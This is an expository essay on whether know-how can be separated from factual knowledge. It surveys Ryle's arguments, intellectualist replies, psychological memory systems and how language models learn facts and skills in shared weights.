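# Knowing that and knowing how: whether learned abilities can be separated from stored knowledge in minds and machines

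## Knowing facts and knowing how to do things

A person can learn a description of the breaststroke by heart and still sink in deep water. That person knows facts about swimming but does not know how to swim, whereas many people who swim every day cannot explain how they do it. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two kinds of knowledge or one kind held in two ways. The modern dispute goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Psychologists face a related question when they study memory, and engineers now face it in language models, computer programs that use one set of stored numbers both to answer factual questions and to translate, calculate and write.

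### Three kinds of knowledge

Introductory courses in epistemology, the study of knowledge, usually begin with the three kinds of knowledge listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Knowing-that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge of a fact and is reported with a "that" clause, as in "Anna knows that Turin is in Italy." Knowing-how, or know-how, is knowing how to do something, such as play the piano or make a pie. Knowledge by acquaintance is the knowledge people have of their mothers, friends and pets from having met them.

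Philosophers also use "acquaintance" in a stricter sense, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* explains as direct access to a thing, without inference. The terminology comes from Bertrand Russell. In a passage that McGinn quotes in *Knowledge of Things*, Russell held that acquaintance with things is logically independent of knowledge of truths, but added that it would be "rash to assume" that anyone ever has acquaintance without knowledge of truths. So two kinds of knowledge might be independent by definition and still occur together in every person.

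Know-how is harder to classify than acquaintance. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, observes that a report of knowing-that relates a person to a true proposition, whereas a report of know-how seems to relate a person to a type of action. Swimming, unlike the proposition that Turin is in Italy, is neither true nor false. But there are also truths about swimming, for instance that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is, or rests on, knowing facts of that sort. Anti-intellectualists reply that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge and that no amount of factual knowledge is equivalent to it. A smaller group, the practicalists, instead reduce knowing-that to know-how. In their view, to know that one is in France just is to be able to say so, give reasons for it and answer questions about it. It is best to begin by using "know-how"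 for whatever a swimmer has that someone who can only recite facts about swimming lacks, without assuming what that is.

### Reflex, habit, ability and skill

People can do things reliably by reflex or habit without showing know-how. A hand jerks back from a hot stove by reflex, without learning or decision. Walking along a pavement is a habit; adults had to learn it once but now do it without minding their steps. Ryle contrasted the pavement walker with a mountaineer who crosses ice-covered rocks in a high wind in the dark. The mountaineer shows skill by testing the ground, saving effort, staying ready for emergencies and keeping any trick that works. In Ryle's account, each exercise of a habit is a copy of the one before, whereas earlier performances of a skill change later ones, so the mountaineer is still learning while walking. Drill is enough to teach a habit, as when a recruit learns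 to slope arms by repeating the same motions, but it is not how anyone learns a skill such as map reading.

Ability is the broadest of these terms and covers whatever someone can do, learned or not. A healthy adult has the ability to lift an arm. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, the philosopher Stanley and the neuroscientist Krakauer (2013) do not count this as a skill, since adults neither acquire it nor improve it by training. In their view, having a skill requires that a person has improved through practice beyond their starting point, and people typically exercise skills intentionally. They connect this intentional exercise with Aristotle's remark that someone with a craft can make mistakes on purpose. Ryle's example is a clown who trips and tumbles much as clumsy people do, but deliberately and after much rehearsal.

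By this standard, some trained capacities are not skills. People get better with practice at judging the tilt of a line in the corner of the eye, but they can hardly help forming the resulting belief. In an experiment that Stanley and Krakauer cite, people even improved at detecting visible motion after training on displays too faint for them to notice. The exact boundary between skills and other trained capacities is debatable, and some philosophers think Ryle made habit out to be more mindless than it is.

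People also keep both kinds of knowledge while they are not using them. A swimmer still knows how to swim while asleep, and Anna still knows where Turin is while thinking about lunch. Ryle compared such lasting conditions to the brittleness of glass, which is its disposition to shatter when struck, but he added that know-how shows itself in indefinitely many ways, while brittleness shows itself in roughly one. An observer therefore has to infer knowledge from a range of performances. What people say is only part of the evidence, even for knowledge or belief about facts. If a skater insists that the ice will hold but keeps to the edge of the pond and calls the children back from the middle, the insistence is weak evidence that the skater believes it.

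### Two neighbouring distinctions

Psychologists' division of long-term memory looks much like the philosophers' division of knowledge. Declarative memory holds facts and events that a person can recall and, usually, state. Procedural memory shows up as improved performance, without recall of what the person learned. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* illustrates the contrast with a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs and their effects and a sculptor's ability to carve stone. Some of the best-known evidence for the distinction comes from people with amnesia, who can improve at a task they do not remember practising.

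Procedural memory is one of several kinds of non-declarative memory. *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) lists habits, skills, simple conditioning and priming under that heading. In priming, encountering a word or picture makes a related response faster or more likely later. These phenomena depend on different parts of the brain, so *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory* treats "non-declarative memory" as a name for a mixed collection rather than a single system.

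A third distinction, between explicit and implicit knowledge, concerns awareness. People are aware of their explicit knowledge and can normally report it, while implicit knowledge affects what they do without their being aware of it. Many researchers use these terms interchangeably with "declarative" and "procedural". *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* describes how the terms became synonyms, and the survey *Unconscious knowledge* largely equates them. This makes it easy to merge all three distinctions and treat knowledge of facts as declarative and explicit, and skills as procedural and implicit.

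*A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge* (Dienes and Perner, 1998) uses an example from early artificial intelligence to explain why the terms cluster. A programmer can give a computer the information that all humans are mortal as a statement, which the program looks up and combines with other statements. Or the programmer can write a procedure that adds "this individual is mortal" whenever a human enters the database. The program can also use the statement for other purposes, such as working out what would follow if it were false. The procedure is fast, but the information is present only while the procedure runs, and the program has no way to consider the rule without applying it. Information in the form of a procedure therefore tends to be hard to access and report. Still, this procedure contains a general fact about humans, and it would be strange to call that fact a skill merely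 because of its format.

In humans, the distinction between knowing how and knowing that also doesn't always match the one between non-declarative and declarative memory. Dienes and Perner report that when an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for anyone to see it and then asks for a list of milk products, people name butter more often than they otherwise would. Psychologists classify this implicit effect as non-declarative memory, but nobody has learned how to do anything. Conversely, someone who has just studied the instructions for changing a bicycle tyre may know how to change one, and can recite every step. As far as anyone can tell, this know-how is stored in declarative memory.

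Stanley and Krakauer add the example of a boxer who is an expert at fighting left-handers but cannot describe his method. He can only throw some punches and say "this is how". They think he knows a fact, namely that *this* is a way to fight a left-hander. An anti-intellectualist will not accept that description, but the wider point does not depend on it. Someone who sees one edge of a strange object can know that this object is partly hidden, but may be unable to express that fact without the word "this". If pointing counts as stating, the boxer can state what he knows, and if it does not, some ordinary factual knowledge cannot be stated. Either way, whether people can put what they know into words is a poor test for telling knowledge of facts from skills.

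Larry Squire, who did much to establish the division of memory systems, wrote that declarative memory concerns recollection and non-declarative memory concerns behavioural change. *A neurobiology of learning beyond the declarative non-declarative distinction* objects that experimenters also detect recollection through behaviour, for example when participants correctly describe the setting in which they studied a word. The objection seems right. Researchers can still distinguish the two kinds of memory, but they do so by comparing one kind of performance with another.

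### How a language model learns from text

Any study of a language model also has to start with performance. The model takes in text and gives the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which start out random, so its first predictions are useless.

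Training changes the network's weights. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Turin is a city in northern Italy". The network receives the words up to "northern" and assigns the next word, "Italy", some probability *p*. The training program then computes a score for this prediction, called the loss, which is commonly −log *p*. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.61 if *p* is 0.2, about 0.11 if *p* is 0.9, and zero if *p* is 1. For each weight, the program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process over a very large amount of text.

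After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The activations, the temporary values the network computes to make its prediction, change with each input. The context is the text the model has when it answers, including the question, the earlier conversation and any document the user has supplied. If a user pastes in the opening hours of a small museum, the model can answer questions about them even though its weights hold nothing about that museum. In a new conversation without the document, the information is gone. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the weights through further training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers.

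Nothing in training is labelled "fact" or "skill", and the finished file contains large grids of numbers. The sentence about Turin shifts the weights towards values that make "Italy" likely after those words. The line "17 + 25 = 42" does the same for "42", and a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet are" does the same for the plural verb. A reader might call these a fact of geography, a piece of arithmetic and a point of grammar, but the training program treats them all as predictions with a loss, and it may adjust the same weight in response to all three.

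A correct answer does not show whether someone has recalled a fact or used a skill. Ryle imagined two schoolboys who give the same right answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote and the other by working it out. Similarly, a model that completes "17 + 25 =" correctly may have stored that particular line, or it may have learned a method that also works for sums that were not in its training data. Testing it on new sums helps to show which. The model's weights are not labelled as facts or skills, but training could still have sorted the two into different places without anyone intending it. Only experiments on the network can settle whether it did.

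### Three senses of "separable"

The question of whether skills are separable from facts may be about concepts, that is, whether one can define knowing how to swim without mentioning any known fact, or define knowing a fact without mentioning any ability. Philosophers ask this version of the question, and they argue about it mainly from examples, from how people talk about knowledge, and from what follows if a proposed definition is right.

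In humans, the question is whether people can gain or lose factual knowledge and skills separately. Psychologists call it a dissociation when damage or some other change affects one capacity but not another. The evidence comes from patients and from experiments on learning.

For machines, we can also ask whether a system can store its facts separately from its skills, and whether an engineer can remove one and leave the other working. Both may be obviously possible in a conventional chess program. If the program keeps a list of standard opening moves in one file and the code that searches for good moves in another, anyone can delete the list and the program will still play, though probably with weaker openings. A neural network does not have separate files for facts and skills.

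The answer to one of these questions is a less reliable guide to the next than one might expect. Two things could be independent in definition and yet never occur apart, as Russell's remark about acquaintance shows. A dissociation between two capacities also does not prove that they are stored separately. A car with a weak battery may fail to start while its radio still plays, although both draw on the same battery, because starting the engine takes far more current. Similarly, damage to a shared store could ruin the more demanding of two capacities and leave the easier one intact.

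The most discussed step is the one from findings about the brain to conclusions about the concepts of knowing that and knowing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that starts from the finding that the declarative and procedural systems are distinct and concludes that some know-how requires no knowledge of facts. The argument also assumes that know-how for bodily movements lies wholly in the procedural system and that all knowledge of facts lies wholly in the declarative one. These two premises match brain systems to ordinary notions of knowledge, which goes beyond any finding about where the brain stores things, and critics have attacked both. Some reply, for instance, that a person may need procedural memory to have know-how without that memory being part of the know-how.

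Where a machine stores what it has learned doesn't settle the conceptual question either. A firm may keep its tax records in one building and its customer records in another, but both buildings contain records. Similarly, an intellectualist could accept that a network handles arithmetic with one group of weights and geography with another, and still hold that know-how is knowledge of facts.

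## Ryle's case against reducing skill to facts

Gilbert Ryle made his case in a presidential address to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945, and again in the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. In both, he attacks a doctrine that *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946) describes as the view that people exercise intelligence only when they think, which means considering propositions. On this view, a practical act such as cooking or moving a chess piece counts as intelligent only because an inner act of thinking accompanies and steers it, typically by supplying a rule about how to proceed. The physical movement of moving a bishop is itself no more intelligent than that of knocking it over by accident.

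Ryle named no opponents, and critics have long suspected that he had none. The philosopher Susanne Langer complained in a 1951 review that readers could not tell whom he was attacking, and Jason Stanley has called the doctrine he attacked manifestly absurd. Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, found several people who held it, including G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price wrote in 1933 that practical activity includes intellectual activity as an essential element, because we control what we do by thinking of a plan or principle. Price's view is close enough to the doctrine to show that Ryle did not invent it.

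The doctrine is about what makes an action intelligent, so someone could reject it and still accept that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. Ryle wanted to refute both, and set out to prove that know-how "cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that". His arguments are stronger against the doctrine than against the claim about knowledge.

### The chess player who knows every maxim

Ryle opened his chapter in *The Concept of Mind* by observing that stupidity is not the same as ignorance, since a well-informed person can be silly. In an example from the address, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactical maxim and trick. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. If playing well consisted in knowing some set of truths, anyone who learned that set would play well. But the stupid player could learn any set of truths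 and still play badly, so playing well must consist in something else.

An intellectualist might say that the stupid player has only learned some sentences by heart, and would play well after seriously considering the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answered that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim then. Even if it came to mind by luck, the player might not see that it fitted the position or how to apply it. Adding a further truth about how to apply the maxim doesn't help, because the player has to apply that too. Being convinced of a maxim doesn't ensure that someone acts on it either. Ryle reported that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while filling and lighting his pipe.

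Intellectualists also reply that a good player who has never heard the maxims knows them "implicitly". Ryle considered this an evasion. The stupid player knows the same maxims explicitly, so implicit knowledge of them does not explain why the good player plays better.

The best reply to Ryle is that know-how depends on how a person grasps a truth, as well as on which truth it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of a fact grasped under a "practical mode of presentation". The philosopher Carlotta Pavese compares this to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the machine can already carry out. On this view, the stupid player grasps "control the centre" as advice but cannot break it down into moves, and so lacks knowledge that the good player has. Critics suspect that this account assumes the know-how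 it is meant to explain, since a person who grasps a task in this way must already have the abilities that the steps require. Intellectualists who give this reply can still claim that know-how is knowledge of facts, but they concede that nobody can pass on a skill by reciting truths, which is a large part of what Ryle wanted to establish.

### The regress

Ryle relied most heavily on a regress argument. Considering a proposition is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required first considering propositions intelligently, that earlier act would require another before it, and nobody could ever start. Ryle compared this to a world where people hope to borrow money but nobody has any to lend.

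Later philosophers turned the argument directly against the claim that know-how is knowledge of facts. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the contemplation argument has four premises:

1. Whoever does something employs know-how for doing it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition.
3. To employ knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.
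4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something a person does.

Suppose Anna swims a length. She employs her know-how (premise 1), which is knowledge of some proposition *p* (premise 2), so she has to contemplate *p* (premise 3). Contemplating *p* is also something she does, so it requires know-how too. That know-how is knowledge of another proposition, *q*, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end, so she could never start swimming. Since people do swim, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects premise 2.

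Carl Ginet instead rejected premise 3. Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes a 1975 passage in which Ginet describes leaving a room. He knows that he can open the door by turning the knob and pushing, and he shows this knowledge by doing so "quite automatically", without putting the proposition into words even silently. This seems right, and it applies to most of the facts people act on. Some scholars think Ryle only meant to show that people can act on knowledge without first contemplating it, in which case Ginet was agreeing with him.

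Premise 1 is also too broad. A clumsy person who trips does not employ know-how, unlike Ryle's clown, who trips on purpose. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a proposition without intending to, as a driver may do on seeing a red light. Alva Noë has suggested that such contemplation could be intentional but unconscious, but it is hard to see why it would always have to be intentional.

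The "employment" version drops contemplation and replaces premise 3 with the claim that anyone who employs knowledge of a proposition also employs separate know-how for employing that knowledge. If know-how is always knowledge of a proposition, employing this know-how requires more know-how, and so on without end. An intellectualist can answer that people usually do nothing extra to employ what they know. For example, a driver who knows that the light is red simply brakes. Stanley adds that the argument would also count against Ryle's own view, because if employing a known fact takes further know-how, so should employing know-how.

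Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, defends Ryle on this last point. Skills are dispositions, and nothing has to come between a disposition and the event that triggers it. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, striking it is enough to produce the note. But Weatherson accepts that knowing a fact is also a kind of disposition. The employment version therefore still does little to settle the dispute, since each side can say that the knowledge it favours works without further help.

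Weatherson makes more progress by denying that only intentional acts can be intelligent or stupid. Forgetting a friend's birthday is stupid, although hardly anyone does it on purpose, and remembering the right thing can likewise be smart. In one of his examples, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties he attends rarely go well. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says yes. It would have been stupid to think about whether aliens might invade. Thinking of Jack was smart, even though she didn't first decide which possibility to consider.

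This lets the regress start again without requiring any contemplation or intention. Suppose that intelligent performances always draw on know-how, that know-how is always knowledge of facts, and that people can be intelligent or stupid in choosing which facts to use. Suzy's choice of fact was intelligent, so it must have drawn on a second known fact. If her choice of that second fact was also intelligent, it must have drawn on a third, and so on.

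Stanley answers that bringing a fact to mind can go well or badly but cannot be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson sees no difference between its going well and its being intelligent, since on his view intelligence just is the good operation of a person's cognitive system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives intellectualists another reply. Remembering to check a car's blind spot may be evidence of a driver's know-how without having been guided by it, just as a tree's rings show its age without being guided by it. This reply stops the regress but does not explain why the right thing came to the driver's mind.

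An intellectualist could still say that Suzy knew which considerations were relevant and that this knowledge directly guided her. Weatherson replies with the case of Bob, who is trying to solve a puzzle about functions from fractions to fractions. Bob knows that it often helps to rewrite such puzzles in terms of pairs of whole numbers, and would say so at once if asked. Nobody asks him, the idea never occurs to him, and he fails. He knows the relevant fact but lacks the skill of thinking of it at the right time. Such lapses are common, so people can have the knowledge without the skill in practice as well as in theory. Weatherson concludes only that intellectual skill is not identical to any piece of factual knowledge. He allows that such knowledge often produces skill or forms part of it, and he makes no claim about what people mean by "know how".

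Small raises a similar problem about bodily action. Someone may know that she could open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door or telling someone else to open it. She may sensibly choose the knob and then twist it so hard that it comes off. Knowing that each method works explains neither the sensible choice nor the stupid execution. Stanley holds that automatic mechanisms apply a person's knowledge to the situation. Small objects that the person would then deserve no more credit for a deft movement than for the widening of her pupils in dim light. Fridland's *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) also argues that automatic mechanisms cannot give intellectualists an adequate account of skilled action. One could reply that these mechanisms, unlike the pupil reflex, owe their quality to the person's training, but Small doubts that a capacity's history is enough to make its present use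 intelligent.

The regress refutes the doctrine that an agent must consider propositions before every intelligent act. It does not prove that know-how is something other than knowledge of facts. But anyone who thinks that know-how is knowledge of facts still has to explain how an agent comes to use the right fact at the right moment.

### The pupil who cannot infer

Ryle adapted another regress from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Suppose a pupil accepts that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. The pupil understands the sentence "The match is off" but doesn't see that it follows. The teacher adds a third statement, that if the first two are true, the match is off. The pupil accepts this but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher then adds that if the first three statements are true, the match is off, and the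 pupil accepts that too. The list can grow forever without the pupil drawing the conclusion.

According to Ryle, the teacher mistakenly treats a rule of inference as one more fact to learn. Knowing the rule means being able to infer some facts from others, and people show it by drawing valid conclusions and spotting fallacies. A dull pupil may know many of the logicians' formulas by heart, while a sharp one argues well without ever having heard of logic.

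Stanley replies that a pupil who accepts both original statements but cannot draw the conclusion doesn't understand the word "if", because understanding it includes being disposed to make such inferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning, whose critics include Timothy Williamson, Stanley's co-author in defending intellectualism. Another reply is that the pupil knows the rule but cannot see that it applies to this case. Ryle would hardly object, because he thought no further statement could enable the pupil to see that the rule applies.

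A better intellectualist reply is that the example makes knowledge of facts look too passive. Weatherson agrees with Stanley that knowing something is more than having a sentence stored in the brain, and can partly consist in being disposed to use it. On this view, a pupil who never uses the rule does not fully know it, so the example no longer shows that rules are not truths. But the reply works by treating knowledge of a fact as partly an ability, which Ryle already thought it was.

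### Degrees and teaching

Ryle's fourth argument draws on how people talk about knowledge and how they learn. People can partly know how to do something, and can get better at it, but in *The Concept of Mind* he claims that nobody speaks of partly knowing a fact. A teacher can impart a truth in a moment, whereas a method takes practice. If know-how comes in degrees and knowledge of a fact does not, they cannot be the same thing.

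Pavese's answer to the first, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that knowledge of answers to questions also comes in degrees. Someone who can name eight of the twelve guests at a party knows in part who came, and one person can know a better answer than another. Yet knowing who came is surely a matter of knowing facts. In the same way, a cook who knows some of the steps in making a pie may know in part how to make one, even if each step is a fact the cook either knows or doesn't.

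This is a good answer to the point about language. Learning is harder to account for, since a violinist may practise one passage for months after being told everything there is to say about playing it. Pavese appeals to practical modes of presentation. On this account, a player needs time to gain a practical grasp of the passage, and so gradually learns more of the answer to the question of how to play it. Gradual learning is therefore compatible with intellectualism, but it is not evidence for it, because Ryle would expect the same slow improvement. The two sides disagree about whether the violinist improves by learning more of an answer.

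### Intelligence as a manner of acting

Ryle proposed instead that to do something intelligently is to do one thing in a certain manner. A careful driver, for example, need not perform a separate act of taking care while driving. Making a joke takes intelligence, but nobody does it by working through an argument. People can stop to think before they act, but that thinking is another activity they can do well or badly.

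This view needs a way to distinguish skill from reliable but mindless behaviour. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but that doesn't make either of them intelligent. Ryle again explains the difference by contrasting drill, which is enough for habits, with training. People in training learn to judge their own results, to recognise and correct mistakes, and eventually to improve without a teacher. The contrast isn't absolute, since Ryle accepted that skills contain habits. Small adds that in Ryle's view people use the same skill in many activities. A pianist, for example, uses it to play, to hear what went wrong in a pupil's performance and to explain a difficult passage.

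Ryle argued that the existence of manuals does not show that skill comes from rules, because people first learn to do things well and others then extract rules from what they do. His examples are Izaak Walton on fishing, Mrs Beeton on cooking and Aristotle on reasoning. The rules, which he called "banisters for toddlers", help learners and can also help an expert who is temporarily at a loss.

Ryle also thought it awkward for intellectualists that rules are usually instructions, which are neither true nor false. That point is weak, because an instruction such as "Whisk the eggs first" corresponds to a claim that is true or false, namely that whisking the eggs first is a way to make a light omelette. His claim that skilled practice comes before the rules for it is more plausible, though it cannot hold for every individual. Somebody must have cooked well before anyone could write a good cookbook,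 but a beginner today may read the book first.

### Whether Ryle was an anti-intellectualist

Philosophers today usually call Ryle an anti-intellectualist and take him to have held that know-how is an ability or a set of dispositions. Small thinks this misreads him. Some anti-intellectualists, such as Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote that "mindedness is the enemy of embodied coping", hold that thought plays no part in skill at its best. Ryle, by contrast, held that people who act skilfully are thinking what they are doing, and that this thinking is part of the act. Small concedes that Ryle never fully explained how that can be.

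Kremer reaches the same conclusion on historical grounds. When Ryle wrote, "intellectualism" and "anti-intellectualism" were already common terms in a debate about whether reason or instinct drives human behaviour. Kremer argues that Ryle was looking for a middle way. The evidence is indirect, because Ryle owned books from both sides but Kremer cites no passage in which Ryle addresses the anti-intellectualists of his day.

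In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney argues that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" as technical terms, and that in everyday speech the two are often interchangeable. If her puppy has learned to sit on command, she can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should sit when told, without crediting him with two kinds of knowledge.

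These readings correct a caricature, but Ryle was still an anti-intellectualist in one sense, because he says outright in the address that no amount of factual knowledge is equivalent to know-how. The label is wrong if it implies that he thought skill was mindless.

### Does knowing a fact require know-how?

Ryle ended his address by arguing that knowing-that presupposes knowing-how. His first reason was that to know a truth, a person must have discovered or established it, which takes skill in testing and checking. This fits scientists better than people who learn that Turin is in Italy by being told, although even they must know how to understand a sentence.

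His second reason is that someone who has learned a fact must be able to use it to count as still knowing it. Suppose a man once worked out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a memorised list. When he hears how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far it is from Oxford. When a map shows him that Banbury is about as far from Oxford as Henley is, he cannot say how far that is, or criticise anyone else's bad estimate. Ryle compared having a fact in this way to a museum's possession of an exhibit, and real knowledge to having a tool in a workshop. He thought we would say that the man no longer knows the distance, or has stored it where he cannot get at it.

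If this is right, knowing a fact requires some know-how, but it does not follow that knowing a fact *is* know-how. Practicalists make that further claim. Stephen Hetherington, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies knowing something with being able to represent it accurately in various ways: "The knowledge as such is the ability as such."

Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, support this view with neuroscience. They start from the claim that brains build internal models of the body and its surroundings. In parts of the visual cortex, for instance, neighbouring groups of cells respond to neighbouring areas of the visual field. The models also work without direct input. The visual system uses the surrounding image to fill in the blind spot, where the eye has no receptors, and memory keeps information about things long after they have gone. On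 this account, knowing a fact means knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact itself, store traces of it and use it to guide action when needed. Exercising this know-how is also part of the knowledge. An animal without language can therefore know that food is in a certain place. A person who can also readily put the fact into words knows it explicitly.

Piccinini and Hetherington's account covers only basic knowledge of the surrounding world. They leave scientific theories and *a priori* knowledge, which does not rest on experience, for later work. They also consider the objection that people know things and brains do not, and reply that explaining what a person knows requires looking at how the person's parts work. However, few people would say that a stomach knows how to digest food, and an intellectualist could similarly accept everything they report about the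 brain but deny that building an internal model is a case of knowing how to do something.

Bob's failure with the puzzle raises a different difficulty. He knew that rewriting the puzzle in whole numbers might help, but could not use that fact when he needed it. If knowing a fact includes knowing how to use it when needed, Bob seems not to have known this one. Ryle might have accepted that and classed Bob with the man who recites distances. Weatherson counts Bob as knowing the fact because he would use it often enough on other occasions. A practicalist can agree, but then has to say how often, and in what circumstances, people must be able to use a fact to count as knowing it.

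## The case that know-how is knowledge of facts

For half a century most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that know-how is a kind of knowing-that, and a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews credits the article with rekindling the debate. Stanley (2011) defended the thesis at book length in *Know How*. Stanley and Williamson reject Ryle's regress argument and also offer a positive argument that starts from the way people report knowledge.

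### From grammar to knowledge

Suppose Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper, what to do in an emergency and how to ride a bicycle. These three reports have the same grammatical form, in which a question follows the verb "knows". On the standard theory in linguistics, such a report is true if the person knows a proposition that answers the question. Hannah knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows, for example, that the station kiosk sells them. Stanley and Williamson saw no reason to make an exception for "how", so on their view Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows a proposition that answers that question.

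The phrase "how to ride a bicycle" leaves out who is to ride, and whether the question is how that person should ride or how they could. Both have to be filled in to identify the proposition that someone who knows how to ride knows. A road-safety officer who has never cycled may know how people should ride, namely with lights on and on the correct side of the road. A physicist may know how anyone could keep a bicycle upright, namely by steering into the fall. A friend deciding whether to lend Hannah a bicycle is asking instead whether she knows how she herself could ride.

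Knowing one answer to that question is enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a cook who has only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta. On the full analysis, then, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if there is some way *w* such that she knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

Stanley adds that the usual reasons for setting know-how apart apply equally to knowing when and knowing where. *Skill* (Stanley and Williamson, 2017) quotes his example of a baseball fielder, who acts on his knowledge of *when* to raise the mitt as automatically as he catches the ball. If catching automatically showed that knowing how to catch is not knowledge of facts, as people infer, the same would follow for knowing when to raise the mitt. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the word "how" is special. Ryle could answer that knowing when to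 raise the mitt is part of the same skill, and that he never meant his distinction to depend on the words "that" and "how".

### Objections to the linguistic argument

John Bengson and Marc Moffett accept that know-how involves representing a way of acting, but deny that the thing known is a proposition. In their view, "Hannah knows how to ride" means roughly "Hannah knows a way to ride", and she knows that way somewhat as people know Paris. Since people can know Paris partly or well, this would explain why know-how comes in degrees. English does have phrases that begin with a question word but refer to a thing, such as "what the waiter brought" in "Anna ate what the waiter brought", which refers to food.

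Grammatical tests suggest that "how to" phrases express questions rather than refer to things. One can say that Anna has always known how to swim and never wondered how, and what people wonder about is a question. Phrases that refer to things can follow "believe", as in "Mark believed what the witness told him", but nobody says "Mark believed how to swim".

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Bengson and Moffett describe a swimmer from the tropics who does not know what snow or an avalanche is. Making swimming movements is a way to escape an avalanche, and the swimmer is thoroughly familiar with those movements, but does not know how to escape an avalanche. Bengson and Moffett therefore require not only familiarity with a way of doing something but also a correct and complete conception of it, which is close to requiring that the person has got something right about it.

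English grammar might be a poor guide to what know-how is. In 2003 the philosopher Ian Rumfitt pointed out that French, Italian, Spanish and Russian can all report know-how without a question word. The French "Marie sait nager", for example, is literally "Marie knows to swim". Stanley replied that these sentences contain an unspoken "how". This reply does not work for the Russian verb *umet'*, which takes an infinitive but never a question or a "that" clause. Ditter added in 2016 that a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for knowing, but does not know how to play it, using *umet'*. If the two constructions report different states, the English "knows how" may be ambiguous between them, in which case Stanley and Williamson have analysed only one of its meanings.

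The Russian sentence can also be understood to mean that John knows how one plays the piano but not how he himself could play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply and adds an argument from translation. If "John knows how to play" correctly translates the sentence with *umet'*, both sentences are true in the same circumstances, so the Russian sentence requires whatever knowledge the English one does. But someone who started from Russian could take *umet'* to relate a person to an activity, and then conclude by the same argument that the English sentence does so as well. The reply shows that intellectualists can account for the Russian evidence, but English grammar is weaker evidence for their view once other languages suggest a different one.

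Alva Noë and several others object more generally that grammar cannot settle what kind of mental state know-how is. People say that the sun rises, for example, but nobody takes this as evidence about astronomy. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, rejects intellectualism but thinks Noë's objection is inadequate. The linguistic premises have support independent of know-how, so a critic should say which of them is false or where the reasoning goes wrong, and Noë does neither.

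Glick's demand is reasonable. If it is literally true that Hannah knows how to ride, and this means that she knows a certain proposition, then she knows that proposition, whatever her brain is like. But the argument does not establish what knowing it requires. Grammar leaves open the possibility that nobody could know the proposition in the relevant way without being able to ride.

### A truth that keeps nobody afloat

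A swimming instructor points to someone doing the crawl and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The instructor is right and the beginner believes it, so she now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim. According to the analysis, she therefore knows how to swim, even though she still can't swim.

Stanley and Williamson saw this problem in 2001 and answered it with the practical mode of presentation, which intellectualists also use to explain Ryle's stupid chess player. To see what a mode of presentation is, suppose John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire and does not realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that *that man* is on fire but not that *he himself* is. Both beliefs attribute the same thing to the same man, but only the second would make John roll on the ground. Philosophers say that John thinks of one man under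 two modes of presentation. Similarly, Stanley and Williamson hold that the beginner and a swimmer know the same truth about the crawl, but only the swimmer knows it under a practical mode of presentation. They say little about what this involves, except that it is like thinking of oneself as oneself and brings with it "certain complex dispositions".

John Koethe suspected in 2002 that the analysis relied on the know-how it was meant to explain. Stanley and Williamson accept that people who know how to do something can do it unless an obstacle such as a broken leg prevents them. Suppose that Hannah knew under a practical mode of presentation that *w* was a way for her to ride, but did not know how to carry out *w*. She might then be unable to ride even though no obstacle prevented her, which Stanley and Williamson rule out. So the practical mode of presentation must include knowing how to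 carry out *w*, and the analysis explains one piece of know-how by another.

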